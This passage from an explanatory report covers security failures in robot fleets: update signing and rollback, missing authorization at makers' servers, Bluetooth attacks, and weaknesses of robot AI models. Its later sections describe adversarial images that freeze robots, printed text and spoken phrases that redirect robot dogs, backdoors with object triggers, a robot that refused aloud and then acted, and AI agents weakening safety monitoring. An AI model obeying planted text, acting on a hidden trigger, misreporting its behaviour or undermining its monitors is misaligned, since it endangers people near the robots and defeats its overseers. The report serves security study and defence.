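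Computers with little memory may check only the director's signature, so a stolen director key is enough to install harmful software on them. A robot's motor controller could be such a computer. The director also has to check signatures, because each controller signs a report of the software it is running. *zk-ScalHard* points out that for a car with 100 controllers, the director has to check 100 signatures each time the car connects.

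If keys are stolen, the root keyholders can cancel them and issue new ones. Uptane still recommends updating the affected vehicles by hand, for example at a dealership, because the maker cannot be sure what is running on them. For a robot fleet, this could mean sending a technician to every site.

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) cites a mathematical proof for Uptane 2.0. Such a proof concerns the design, and companies can still make mistakes when they write or configure their own systems. Attacks on the build system are also outside Uptane's scope. If an intruder inserts harmful code before the maker signs the file, all the signatures will be valid. They will also be valid if the code contains an honest mistake, so neither TUF nor Uptane would have stopped a faulty update that Jeep or Tesla had properly signed.

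### Going back to the old version

An operator has to prepare for a rollback before the release. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) treats a new version as provisional throughout its live trial. The system keeps a record of the old version so that it can switch back and log the change. If the supervising program crashes during the trial, a careless design ends the trial but leaves the robot running the untested version. The program by Qin and colleagues restores the old version before reporting the error.

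Even a completed rollback may not repair the robot. The Independent reported that some Roomba owners still had problems after returning to the earlier software. The update may have changed a map or setting that the old version then misread, though iRobot did not confirm this. A rollback also removes whatever the update improved. On the Dyson Community forum, an owner of two robot vacuums wrote that an apparent downgrade had solved a network problem but removed a better suction mode.

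Security makes rollback harder still. Old versions often contain known flaws, and an intruder could try to reinstall them, so Uptane blocks older software by default. Each file carries a release counter, and a vehicle rejects any file with a lower count than the one it has installed. Once the counter has been raised, the maker can return to an older version only by giving it a higher count and signing it again with offline keys, which takes time while a faulty update is spreading. Uptane suggests raising the counter only when a return to the old version would be dangerous, so that makers can still roll back ordinary updates quickly.

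### Slow release or quick repair

When an update repairs a dangerous fault, a slow release leaves some robots running the faulty software for longer. If that software causes one dangerous failure per 2,000 robot-days, the fleet of 10,000 has five a day, and about 27 occur before the six-day schedule above is complete. If a bad repair sent to everyone at once would cause 1,000 such failures, and staging would catch it with little harm, the slow release is better only when the chance of a bad repair is above 2.7%. An engineer who wrote the repair overnight may find it hard to be confident that the chance is lower than that.

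Makers can often reduce the danger while they test a repair, so they don't have to choose between rushing the repair and leaving the danger in place. Tesla turned off automatic braking, which removed a useful protection but left drivers able to brake for themselves. FCA changed a policy on its servers. Because cars don't have to install anything, a server change works quickly but can also reach every machine at once, so it needs a test group too.

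Machines that can stay idle until a fix is installed should do so. Husqvarna's *Important safety information regarding Automower® 435X AWD & Automower® 535 AWD* describes five fires caused by worn batteries in two models of robot mower. The company planned one update for December to improve charging and another for February to monitor the batteries. The CPSC, the American consumer safety regulator, told owners in *Husqvarna Recalls All Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* to stop using the mowers and download the update.

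A hospital may find it harder to do without a machine. Zimmer Biomet warned hospitals in September 2021 that its brain surgery robot, ROSA One, could position its arm wrongly after a restart. According to Fierce Biotech, the company expected to have corrected software by February 2022 and to have it installed everywhere by May. One complaint was that the system had placed an electrode inaccurately on a patient's brain.

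Waymo had to weigh speed against caution after the San Francisco blackout. Three days later, it announced a fleet-wide update meant to let its cars cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive (2025) described the release as still under way on 5 January 2026. A quick release made sense because another power cut could have jammed the streets again. But the update also reduced the cars' requests for human confirmation, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. A wrong decision at a junction where the cars had been unsure could cause a fatal crash.

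A small test group would have helped little, because a car may drive for weeks without meeting a dark signal. The best test data probably came from the blackout itself, when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Engineers could replay those crossings with the new software. Even a replay with no mistakes would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 2,300, which could still mean mistakes in a large blackout, with its thousands of crossings a day. Waymo's announcement included no test results. The company could also have suspended the service early in the next power cut, so it had the option of taking some weeks over the release.

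## Break-ins that reach a whole fleet

If a server accepts orders for any robot from anyone who can log in, an intruder can command the whole fleet without stealing a signing key. When the owner of a robot vacuum opens the maker's app, the server should use credentials to check who is connecting (authentication). It should also check what that person may do, such as start their own vacuum but not the neighbour's (authorization). A hotel that gives each guest a card but lets every card open every room has authentication without authorization.

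Suppose thieves steal 1% of the logins in a fleet of 10,000 robots. They can command only 100 robots if the server checks authorization properly, but otherwise the first stolen login gives them all 10,000. They may not need to steal a login, because anyone who buys a robot gets a valid one.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading the messages between a robot and its server, but it does not protect against an attacker who has logged in, because that attacker is already at one end of the encrypted connection.

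### No proper check at the server

An early case began in late 2021, when a researcher at the hospital security company Cynerio noticed odd network traffic from a hospital lift and traced it to the server that controlled the building's TUG robots. These robots, made by Aethon, deliver medicines and supplies and can carry hundreds of pounds. Cynerio (2022) reported five flaws in the server. The server relied on security checks that ran in the user's web browser, where an attacker could bypass them, and one flaw allowed control of the robots without a login.

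The robots in that hospital had no internet connection. Cynerio found internet-connected robots at several other hospitals and reported that it could control them from its own laboratory. An intruder could have set a robot's speed, sent it into a lift or opened its medicine drawers. The researchers did not try most of these actions because they considered them too dangerous.

Thousands of TUG robots worked in hundreds of hospitals at the time. The control server was typically inside the hospital, so an intruder would have had to break into each site separately, but the flaws affected every site with the older software. Aethon fixed the flaws before Cynerio published its findings. According to the US health department's *ICS Advisory* (2022), the company checked the firewalls at all locations and updated the servers. At some hospitals it also had to replace the robots' firmware.

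Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company whose robots carry food in restaurants and medicines in hospitals, had a similar gap in a service that all its customers shared. The service checked for a valid login but not for permission to use a particular robot. In *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*, BobDaHacker (2025) wrote that anyone with a login could send any robot anywhere, change its settings and look up its past jobs. The researcher guesses that the fleet has hundreds of thousands of robots or more. The post describes commands the service would accept but doesn't describe a customer's robot moving in response, and its scenarios of misdirected medicine and of cleaning robots in operating rooms are speculation.

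BobDaHacker reported the flaw to Pudu on 12 August 2025, got no answer, and eventually warned some of Pudu's largest customers, including a Japanese group with more than 7,000 restaurants. Pudu then replied within 48 hours and repaired the service two days later. BobDaHacker's post originally accused the company of ignoring the reports. After meeting with Pudu, BobDaHacker added a correction on 3 September, writing that the first emails had not reached the company and that its engineers began work as soon as they saw the report. Pudu has since set up an address for security reports, which might have prevented most of the two-week delay.

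### The DJI Romo and its 7,000 neighbours

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wrote a program to drive his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. The program connected to DJI's servers with his own vacuum's credentials, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026). He could watch their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw floor plans of the homes they cleaned.

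DJI's message broker had no rules limiting which messages a user could read (DroneXL, 2026). Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. He located a journalist's vacuum, confirmed that it was cleaning with 80% of its battery left, and, from another country, produced an accurate map of the home.

The reports document Azdoufal's access to the vacuums' data better than his control over their movement. Hollister (2026), in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, wrote that thousands of the vacuums began following Azdoufal's commands. Popular Science lists access to cameras, audio, maps and status data, and says he chose not to exploit the flaw. None of the reports describes a vacuum hitting anyone or anything.

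Counts of the exposed devices range from 6,700 to more than 10,000. According to TechSpot, about 6,700 were vacuums and several thousand were DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers. Other outlets round the number of vacuums up to 7,000. A widely shared post about "over 10 000 robots" therefore seems to have counted the power stations as robots. A Romo costs about $2,000, so access to the other vacuums cost roughly 30 cents each.

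DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January and repaired it with two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February. Between those dates, a spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still sending him data, according to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026). The first update had not reached all of DJI's servers, and an attacker needs only one unpatched server.

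Azdoufal also reported at least two other flaws, which were still unfixed on 17 February. One let owners view their own vacuum's camera without the security code. The Verge withheld details of another because it was more serious. DJI later wrote in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had fully resolved the original flaw and found no evidence that anyone had misused user data. It attributed the activity on its servers "primarily" to researchers' tests, which leaves some of it unexplained.

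### A separate certificate for every Shark vacuum

Robots in a fleet need limits on what their credentials can control, as well as credentials of their own. Each Shark vacuum, made by the American company SharkNinja, carried a digital certificate that identified it to Amazon's cloud service. The company had not restricted each certificate to its own vacuum, so a certificate from one could send commands to others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. A security tester quoted in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, called this a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

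The researcher who found the flaw, known as tokay0, took control of a second vacuum he had bought and viewed its camera feed. He also monitored one of Amazon's cloud regions for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of those vacuums, 673,816 (44%) replied to a test message connected with the command function, about 100 times the number of exposed Romo vacuums. The replies suggest that many of them were open to the same attack, but tokay0 did not try it on them.

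Each certificate worked only in its own cloud region, so an attacker who stole one could not use it to reach every Shark vacuum in the world. This limit came from how the cloud service handled certificates, but it had the same effect as deliberately dividing the fleet.

The researcher reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja promised a fix by 10 July but missed the date, and he published his findings that month. The company fixed the flaw on 20 July, twenty weeks after the first report, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). It made the fix in its own cloud system, so it did not have to update any vacuums.

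### A talking robot with a changed memory

By August 2026 Azdoufal had found another exposed fleet, made up of Energize Lab's Eiliko, a small companion robot that talks with its owner through a large language model. The press reported the exposure in October. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

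He demonstrated his control on one robot, which a reporter had bought for the test. After he changed its stored memory and how its model responded, the robot got the reporter's name wrong, said both parents had been killed in a crash and argued that the Earth is flat. In a later test, it issued sexually explicit, coercive commands. Some safeguards still worked, and it warned against getting into a stranger's car.

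Azdoufal changed what Eiliko had stored, rather than misleading a model through what it sees or hears. He said that an attacker could make such changes to the whole fleet at once, but he did not demonstrate that. The robot's danger lies in what a lonely or very young owner might do on its advice, since it has no blade and cannot knock anyone over. The company would not answer questions about the findings.

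### One password for every Yarbo

Yarbo sells a tracked yard robot for about $5,000 that can mow grass, blow snow or trim edges, depending on its attachment. In 2026 researchers found several flaws in it, each serious on its own. According to *CVE-2026-7414* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, all units with the affected software had the same administrator password, which owners could not change. Hollister explains that an owner with enough technical skill could set a new one, but the next software update restored the old one.

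The phone app also contained a login, shared by all users, that gave access to messages from the whole fleet. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, lists this flaw separately from the missing authorization on Yarbo's servers. According to the advisory, removing the shared login would not have been enough because any other stolen login could still have given access to the fleet.

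Another flaw was that the robot's own message broker accepted commands without authentication from any device on the same local network, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026). This exposed one household at a time, whereas the missing authorization on the servers exposed everyone.

### A hidden way in

The same robots had a remote-access route that the manual did not mention. According to AHA!'s disclosure record, *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), owners could not switch it off, and it survived a factory reset. An attacker with the shared password could use it to gain deep control of a robot's computer from anywhere on the internet.

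Yarbo had built the route so that its engineers could diagnose faults remotely. Many makers have good reason to want such access, since few owners can repair a robot themselves. But a support route that reaches every machine is a shared layer, like the control server or the update channel, and it is easy to overlook because nobody uses it in normal operation.

Reports differ on how many Yarbo robots were exposed. Fox News cites roughly 6,000, from the written report by Andreas Makris, the German researcher who found the hidden route. Kaspersky's *Yarbo's robot mower* (2026) also says he was tracking 6,000 when he published. But Hollister saw a map of about 5,400 robots in the United States and Europe alone, and wrote that Makris was tracking more than 11,000 worldwide. The 6,000 figure may be an earlier or partial count, since a robot appears only once it has connected. ZeroPath (2026) notes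 that Yarbo reports more than 10,000 users, so 11,000 is the better estimate for the whole fleet.

### The test in a California garden

Makris demonstrated his access to Hollister, an editor at The Verge, before they tried anything dangerous. He interrupted a robot mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick while both watched through its camera. He could also retrieve owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and the coordinates of their homes. Hollister visited two owners in California and found the details were correct.

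One of them, a retired network architect named Matt Petach, lent his robot for a test. Petach took part by video call, so Hollister was the only person at the house. Makris, who was nearly 6,000 miles (9,700 km) away in Germany, took over the mower when it was idle and again while it was mowing.

Hollister then lay down in the mower's path to see whether any built-in safety function would stop it. The blades were off, and Makris drove the mower in reverse so that its tracks would reach him first. The mower, which weighs about 200 pounds (91 kg), did not stop. It climbed onto Hollister's chest and pinned him to the ground with part of its weight. Makris then moved it off him, and nobody was hurt.

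The test proved that someone on another continent could drive this mower onto a person. Kaspersky also concludes that the mower has no hardwired protection against obstacles. One run in reverse under manual control cannot establish that, because obstacle avoidance may work only when the mower drives itself. Many mowers stop their blades when they tilt, and this one tilted as it climbed, but its blades were already off, so the test could not show whether they would have stopped.

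Most worryingly, Makris said that an attacker could re-arm a mower by sending another command after someone had pressed its red emergency stop button. TechSpot presents this as something he could do, while Futurism's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man* attributes the claim to him. The test in Petach's garden did not include re-arming the mower.

If Makris is right, the button protects people from a malfunction but not from an intruder. It could also put someone in danger, since a person who has just pressed it may reach under the machine to free a trapped toy. An emergency stop that no software can release would prevent this.

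### Going public before the repair

Researchers usually give a maker time to repair a flaw before they publish it. Makris first contacted Yarbo on 12 April 2026, and customer support assured him that remote access was a safe feature. He published on 7 May without waiting for a repair because he thought the company would not act unless someone shamed it publicly. He risked other people's safety by doing this, since criminals could also learn about the flaw from what he published.

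Yarbo responded within a day. Its co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann said the core findings were accurate and apologised (Yarbo, 2026). The company temporarily disabled the remote-access connections and reset the administrator passwords. It still planned to keep remote access for its own staff, but dropped that plan a few days later. Kohlmann told Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, that owners will have to choose to install remote access.

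The remaining repairs took longer. Yarbo (2026) reported that it had retired the shared password and revoked the shared remote-access credentials. In a second round of repairs, it gave each robot its own certificate and limited users to robots they own or have permission to use. Owners who had taken their robots offline as a precaution had to reconnect them to get the new software. Kohlmann said the company would not give owners the new passwords. This protects the robots but makes it harder for outsiders to check that the hidden route is gone.

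Yarbo acted quickly after publication, which supports Makris's decision to publish, especially since SharkNinja took twenty weeks after a private report. But Yarbo's speed depended on being able to begin the repair on its own servers. If each robot had needed a visit from a technician, publication would have left thousands of bladed machines vulnerable for months. The Aethon case shows that private reporting can also work well when the maker cooperates.

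How a company has treated earlier researchers may affect what the next one does. In 2017 DJI promised $30,000 to Kevin Finisterre, who had found exposed customer data, and then threatened him with prosecution, according to DroneXL. It paid the same amount for the Romo flaw in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

### Spread from robot to robot by radio

Attackers could exploit the flaws at DJI, SharkNinja and Yarbo from anywhere with an internet connection, but they had to be within Bluetooth range to exploit two sets of flaws in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published an attack, UniPwn, that worked on several Unitree models because the models shared built-in encryption keys. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a different Bluetooth attack on the company's G1 humanoid.

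According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the G1 accepted setup messages from anyone nearby. Unitree's cloud service also gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user, even one who didn't own the robot. Laflamme used these and other flaws to gain control of the computer that runs the G1's movement, cameras and speakers.

In principle, both attacks could spread from each hacked robot to others in range. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room. Whether an attack would spread through a large group depends on how many others each hacked robot comes within range of before someone intervenes. If each infects an average of 0.5 others, a single break-in leads to a total of two infected robots. If each infects two others, the total passes 1,000 after nine rounds. The first case probably fits humanoids in separate laboratories, and the second could fit robots that share a factory hall. A robot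 that staff move between sites could carry the infection past any firewall.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and released new robot software on 1 September. That software reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it himself.

Ecovacs, another Chinese company, also relied on a shared secret, a single key for Bluetooth messages to its mowers and vacuums. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* (2025) says that an attacker in range could use the key to control any robot that shared it. To reach many robots, the attacker would have to go from house to house.

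An attack that works only at short range is more worrying when the individual robot is dangerous or important. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a robot dog for armed forces and security teams. Anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch its cameras and trigger its emergency stop. A related flaw let an attacker lock out the real operator. According to INCIBE's notice, no solution had been reported.

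### What the AI coding tool added

Azdoufal used Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers and build his own version. Malwarebytes argues that such tools greatly increase the number of people who can probe connected devices, as does Lichtenberg (2026) in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*.

The Romo case supports this only in part. Azdoufal was not a beginner, since he is a software engineer who heads AI at a property management company, and DJI's servers lacked the check before he started. But he was not looking for a security flaw. Makers have often relied on few people taking the trouble to study how an app works. When a hobbyist can do it just to use a game controller, flaws that went unnoticed for years are likely to be found, possibly by someone less honest.

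Makers can use the same tools on their own software. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic showed Claude models finding logic bugs, which make software do the wrong thing without crashing. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs without hints. A missing ownership check is a logic bug because the server still works correctly for every honest customer. Makers also have an advantage over outside attackers because they can examine the server's code directly.

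### Demonstrated control and feared harm

| Fleet | Robots | Control demonstrated | Feared or claimed | Response and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aethon TUG, 2022 | Thousands, in hundreds of hospitals | Commands to hospital robots from outside | Collisions, missing medicines, blocked lifts | Repaired before publication |
| Pudu, 2025 | Unknown | Service accepted requests for other customers' robots | Misdirected hospital robots | Repaired in August 2025 |
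| DJI Romo, February 2026 | About 6,700 vacuums, plus power stations | Live cameras, sound and floor plans | Mass spying | Main flaw repaired by 10 February |
| Yarbo, May 2026 | About 11,000 | Remote driving, once onto a volunteer | Attack with spinning blades, release of the emergency stop | Repaired in stages from May |
| Shark, July 2026 | 673,816 replied in one region | Full control of the researcher's own vacuum | The same control over strangers' vacuums | Repaired on 20 July |
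| Unitree G1, August 2026 | Those within Bluetooth range | Full control, spread between two robots | Spread through a large group | Cloud repaired in July, robot software in September |
| Energize Lab, October 2026 | 68,000 | Speech and memory of one robot | The same change to all robots at once | Company would not answer questions |

Researchers carried out all the demonstrations, and no one has reported an injury from a criminal takeover in any of these cases. The nearest thing to a criminal attack happened in 2024, when intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and used them to shout slurs and chase pets. Malwarebytes mentions no injuries in its account of the episode. The intruders harassed individual households but did not control the whole fleet.

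This record is only partly reassuring, because attacks may have gone unnoticed. CISA knew of none that used the Yarbo flaws, but a maker that does not check who may command a robot is also unlikely to keep good records of who did, and an owner whose mower suddenly changed course would probably assume it had malfunctioned. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence about what would happen with heavier machines, because the largest exposed fleets of known size were Shark's vacuums and Energize Lab's companion robots, which can do little physical harm.

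The number of robots is a poor guide to the danger. If an attacker started all 11,000 Yarbo robots at once and 1% of them had a person within reach, about 110 people would be in danger, but they would be in 110 different places and most of them could walk away. A hospital might have only 20 delivery robots, but they share corridors and lifts with patients who cannot get out of the way, and one break-in could block several wards at the same time.

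These cases are not unusual among known robot flaws. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database that contains 255 records of flaws specific to robots. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., an attacker could use 167 of them (65.5%) over a network, with no login and no action by the owner. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though it had not tested them. It found confirmed evidence of a repair for only 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. Some makers may have repaired flaws without announcing it, but owners have no way of knowing.

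## One AI model driving many robots

A fleet with no security flaws could still go wrong all at once if its robots share an AI model that makes a bad decision. This matters most for robots that run on a robot foundation model, a large AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. An older factory arm repeats a path that an engineer programmed. A robot with a foundation model can put a package it has never seen into a bin, but nobody programmed its exact movements in advance.

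### From a picture to a movement

Most robot foundation models begin as vision-language models, which learn from a very large collection of images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Developers then train each model on recordings of robots at work until it produces movements instead of words. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that these recordings are far fewer and less varied than the original training data. The robot model therefore usually interprets images much as the original vision-language model did.

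The robot sends the model a camera image and an instruction. The model converts both into lists of numbers that represent the objects in view and the words that refer to them, and a final stage turns these into a movement. In OpenVLA, a freely available model for robot arms, the final stage produces seven numbers one after another, much as a chatbot produces words. These numbers set the hand's position, angle and grip. In π0.5, another robot model, the final stage starts from a random movement and refines it in several steps. With both models, the robot carries out the movement, takes a new picture and sends it to the model to get the next movement.

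*ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for factory robots in which each of these runs of movement lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 10 to 25 centimetres in that time, before the model receives another picture.

A complicated factory job may need three more models. A planner breaks the job into steps, a safety model looks for hazards such as a person standing too close, and a monitor checks whether the robot has finished or failed.

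### Copies on the robots or one shared server

Robots that run on the same AI model share its learned mistakes, whether each robot carries its own copy or one server runs the model for the whole fleet. With a server, each robot needs only a small computer, but a server crash can leave all of them waiting for their next movement command. Engineers can also change the model on the server without sending software to the robots, so the robots have no signed update to check.

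ROSA, which researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and Stanford University published in July 2026, uses a shared server. Jiang and colleagues argue that this saves hardware because a processor that serves one robot is mostly idle while the robot moves. If a prediction takes 80 milliseconds and the movement takes 200, the processor is idle about 70% of the time. A shared processor can use that time for other robots and process several requests together. Handling 16 requests at once roughly tripled or quadrupled the number of predictions per second, though each took longer.

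Data-centre processors are also much faster than those that fit in a robot. One NVIDIA data-centre processor has 29 times the memory bandwidth of its counterpart for robots. Moving computation to a server also saves battery power. The onboard processors of Figure 02, a humanoid robot, use up to half its power, so offloading their work could at most double its running time of about five hours.

The robot still has to turn each planned movement into motor commands, often 100 times a second or more. It also has to react when the server is late. In one of the example set-ups, a robot that receives no planned movement within 200 milliseconds stops and asks again. After three missed deadlines in a row, it calls a person. If the safety model gives a warning, the robot stops and makes a new plan.

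The safety model in the examples checks the scene twice a second and may take up to half a second to respond. Someone who steps in just after an image is captured could walk well over a metre in the almost one second before the warning arrives. Jiang and colleagues therefore intend the model to supplement the robot's onboard safety mechanisms.

ROSA's largest measured gain was a 12.06-fold increase in total movements per second, on an assembly job that needs all four models. When each robot had its own processor for each model, eight processors could serve only two robots, which made 7.4 movements a second between them. With ROSA, the same eight processors served 32 robots, which made 89.4 movements a second in total. Each robot slowed from 3.7 movements a second to 2.8, so the gain came entirely from serving more robots. The number of robots that one failed group of processors could stop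 also rose from two to 32.

ROSA also outperformed simpler ways of sharing the same processors by up to 2.44 times. The simpler systems let robots send requests as soon as they were ready. With 32 robots on the assembly job, the typical answer took more than half a second, and no movement arrived by its deadline. ROSA limits how often each robot can send requests, and 99.96% of its movements arrived on time.

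At 64 robots, the figure was 97.23%. If late answers were independent, some robot would miss three in a row about every ten minutes, compared with once in several years at 32 robots. In practice, one busy processor delays many robots, so the calls for help would tend to come at the same time.

The robots in these measurements were virtual and replayed recorded camera images. The only real robot was an arm that put tools in a bucket. That test confirmed that the system works but did not measure how often it fails. ROSA can also keep spare processors ready in case one breaks down, but like any spare server, they would repeat a bad decision.

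### The same mistake in the same situation

A model's average success rate does not show whether its failures are random or concentrated on certain packages. Suppose a model fails on 1% of packages and the robot may retry three times before it calls a person, as in ROSA's examples. If the failures are random, all four attempts fail for only one package in 100 million. But if the model always fails on the same kind of package, such as those in mirror-like wrapping, retrying does not help, and one package in 100 still needs a person. When a large delivery of these packages arrives, every robot on the site may call for help within minutes.

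To measure the effect of a small visual change, Pang and colleagues covered 5% of a simulated robot's camera image with a plain grey square and ran 40 tasks 50 times each. The success rate of the OpenVLA model fell from 69% to 48%, UniVLA's from 93% to 74%, and π0.5's only from 97% to 94%. Nobody had designed the square to mislead a model, so a smudge or a label might have a similar effect. A new label on every shelf could affect the whole fleet, not just one robot as a smudged lens would.

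A second model can catch such mistakes only if it doesn't share them. In the ROSA tests, the planner and the monitor were the same vision-language model, and the safety model was a smaller model from the same family. If the planner misses a crack in a product, the monitor may miss it too and report the job as done.

### Misleading instructions and images

People can also cause such mistakes on purpose. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) made images that cause a robot model to answer every instruction with its signal for doing nothing. They changed each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice. In simulated tests, the images froze OpenVLA 95.4% of the time, SpatialVLA 73.3% and π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, 59.8%. Random changes of the same size froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two.

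Wang and colleagues needed full access to the model's internal values to make these images, and companies often keep those values secret. They also altered the whole picture, so a real attacker would probably have to tamper with the camera signal rather than just hang up a poster. But a frozen robot is hard to notice, because it can look as if it has finished its task and its heartbeat messages would continue as normal.

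*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers, reports that researchers have also talked robots controlled by language models, including Unitree's Go2 robot dog, into harmful behaviour. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (The Robot Report, 2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, mentions tests in which a robot refused a dangerous request aloud and then carried it out, so a supervisor who checked only its replies would have thought it was safe.

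Instructions can come from sources other than the robot's user. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes research on robots that treat text on signs and posters as instructions. At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 presented a test of this on a real Go2 controlled by two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model, using only the robot's own camera and microphone. Antipov (2026) reports in a Russian trade-press article, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, that phrases spoken nearby could make the robot more aggressive. A printed code contained an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

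The headline says the robot attacked a person, but the article does not describe anyone being hit or give the number of trials or the success rate. BT6 also found a command that turns off obstacle avoidance and a skill in the robot's software called "attack_people", though the name alone does not show what the skill does.

iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reported in June 2026 on a similar demonstration in Taiwan by VicOne, which sells robot security. Using a model it had trained itself, VicOne had taught a robot dog to make a heart shape when shown a picture of a smiling woman and to raise its fists when shown a picture of a boxer. When a researcher put a flyer with bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch. The flyer may also have hidden part of the picture, so one demonstration cannot establish how much the words mattered.

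A flyer with a false warning affects only the robots that see it, and staff can take it down. But when one model drives the whole fleet, the same flyer may work on every robot that passes, and the attacker doesn't have to break into a server. Operators could make their models less responsive to unexpected words, but the robots may then ignore real warnings too.

### Weaknesses inherited from a parent model

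Robots from different makers may react to the same image if their models have a common parent. Pang and colleagues tested this with patterned patches that each covered 5% of the camera image. They designed the patches using only the public parent model, with no access to the robot models. The table shows the share of simulated tasks that each robot model completed.

| Robot model | Parent | No patch | Random pattern | Pattern designed on the parent |
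|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 69% | 49% | 33% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93% | 68% | 46% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | 97% | 95% | 94% |

The designed patches halved the success rates of OpenVLA and UniVLA. A random pattern alone caused more than half of each drop, so the inherited weakness accounts for the remaining 16 points of OpenVLA's loss and 22 points of UniVLA's. Patches designed on an unrelated parent model affected OpenVLA no more than a random pattern did.

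Pang and colleagues say π0.5 held up so well because its training changed much of what it had inherited and because its step-by-step refinement of movements smooths out disturbances.

Two companies can have separate servers, passwords and update channels and still build on the same public parent model, and a fleet operator's contracts may not mention that model. Keeping the parent model's name secret would make an attack harder, but it would also prevent customers from checking whether their suppliers share one.

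### Backdoors in the model or an add-on

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an object or a phrase. In their experiment with the toy knife, Al Nahian and colleagues planted one in a small add-on to a language model.

Backdoors also work in models that control movement directly. VicOne's article in The Robot Report describes two studies from 2025, GoBA and BadVLA. In GoBA, an ordinary object such as a coffee mug triggered the backdoor 97% of the time, and the model performed normally without it. In BadVLA, the backdoor remained effective after further training. A robot maker that adapts a tampered public model could therefore unknowingly pass the backdoor on to every customer. The article omits how many trials the 97% is based on and whether they involved real robots.

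Ordinary testing is a poor defence because testers don't know what trigger to look for. If the trigger would turn up by chance in one test out of 10,000, 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of including it, and without it the model appears to work normally. A staged release can miss the trigger for the same reason, and signing doesn't help if the maker unknowingly signs a tampered model.

The trigger also determines whether the robots fail together. If the trigger is an object, such as a certain mug, and each robot encounters it at a different time, the operator may attribute the separate accidents to ordinary errors. A trigger phrase in an instruction that the fleet manager sends to every robot could make them all fail at once.

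### A model that pursues the wrong goal

A model can err consistently even if no one tampers with it. Developers train it to score well on something they can measure, which may differ from what they want. A warehouse robot trained to move as many items per hour as possible may learn to throw fragile ones.

ROSA's scheduler shows how such a gap could arise in a whole factory. It maximises the number of robot movements that arrive on time, weighted by the value of each task, and counts a movement even if the robot drops the package. The scheduler is a conventional optimisation program that must meet fixed requirements, such as two safety checks a second. A learning system with the same target and permission to edit the requirements might improve its results most easily by checking less often. In the 64-robot test, the safety model used two of the eight processors, which could otherwise have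 produced more movements.

Experiments in which a robot foundation model pursues an unintended goal are hard to find, so there are no rates for this failure to compare with the success rates of attacks using hostile images or backdoors. The nearest evidence comes from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers. In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring.

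### Wrong orders with a valid login

A wrong order from the fleet's own model passes every check meant to keep intruders out, because the sender is genuine and has permission to command the robot, and the message arrives unaltered. Deadlines like those in ROSA catch late answers, but not wrong ones that arrive on time. Stopping a wrong order requires a check on its content, such as a command filter on the robot.

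An AI agent that runs a fleet for its operator could do more damage than a model that only moves robot arms, because it might need permission to assign jobs, change speed limits and release software. If it uses a human operator's login, it can do everything that person can, at any hour and to thousands of robots. The server would also record its actions under that person's name, so investigators might blame the wrong party or start looking for a stolen password. An agent with its own login can have narrower permissions, and its actions are easier to trace.

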